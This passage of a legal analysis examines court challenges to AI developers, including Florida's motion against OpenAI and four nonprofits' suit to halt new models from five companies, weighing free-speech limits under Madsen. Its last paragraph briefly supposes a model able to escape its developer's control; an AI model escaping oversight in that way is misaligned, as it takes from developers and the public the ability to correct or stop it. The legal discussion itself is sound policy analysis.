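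Florida argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed this kind of restraint and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Those endorsements weaken any claim that the danger is imaginary, but they do not waive OpenAI's right to contest this particular order and cannot waive its users' rights. As of early December 2026, the court appears not to have ruled on the motion.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

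Four nonprofits made a broader request on November 12, asking the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*).

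The First Amendment would apply even though the plaintiffs are private groups, because a judge would issue the order. *Madsen* also began as a private lawsuit. But this case may end before a judge reaches the free-speech question, because private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. These groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI.

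If the case gets further, a court should treat development and deployment differently. An order against letting AI systems improve themselves inside a company may affect no speech interest that a court would recognize, and might only have to meet the ordinary rules for injunctions. An order against deploying any new model would keep the public from using it, so *Madsen* would probably apply. That order would cover models that have caused no harm and some that do not exist yet, much as the 300-foot rule in *Madsen* covered peaceful conversations. The nonprofits also cannot show that these companies have already disobeyed a narrower injunction.

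The plaintiffs' best reply is that the danger comes from the whole method of development, so a judge who waited for each new model to misbehave would act too late. A court could accept that argument for a model with a demonstrated ability to escape its developer's control, but it would need much more evidence to accept it for every new model from five companies. Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had responded to the complaint as of November 13. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.
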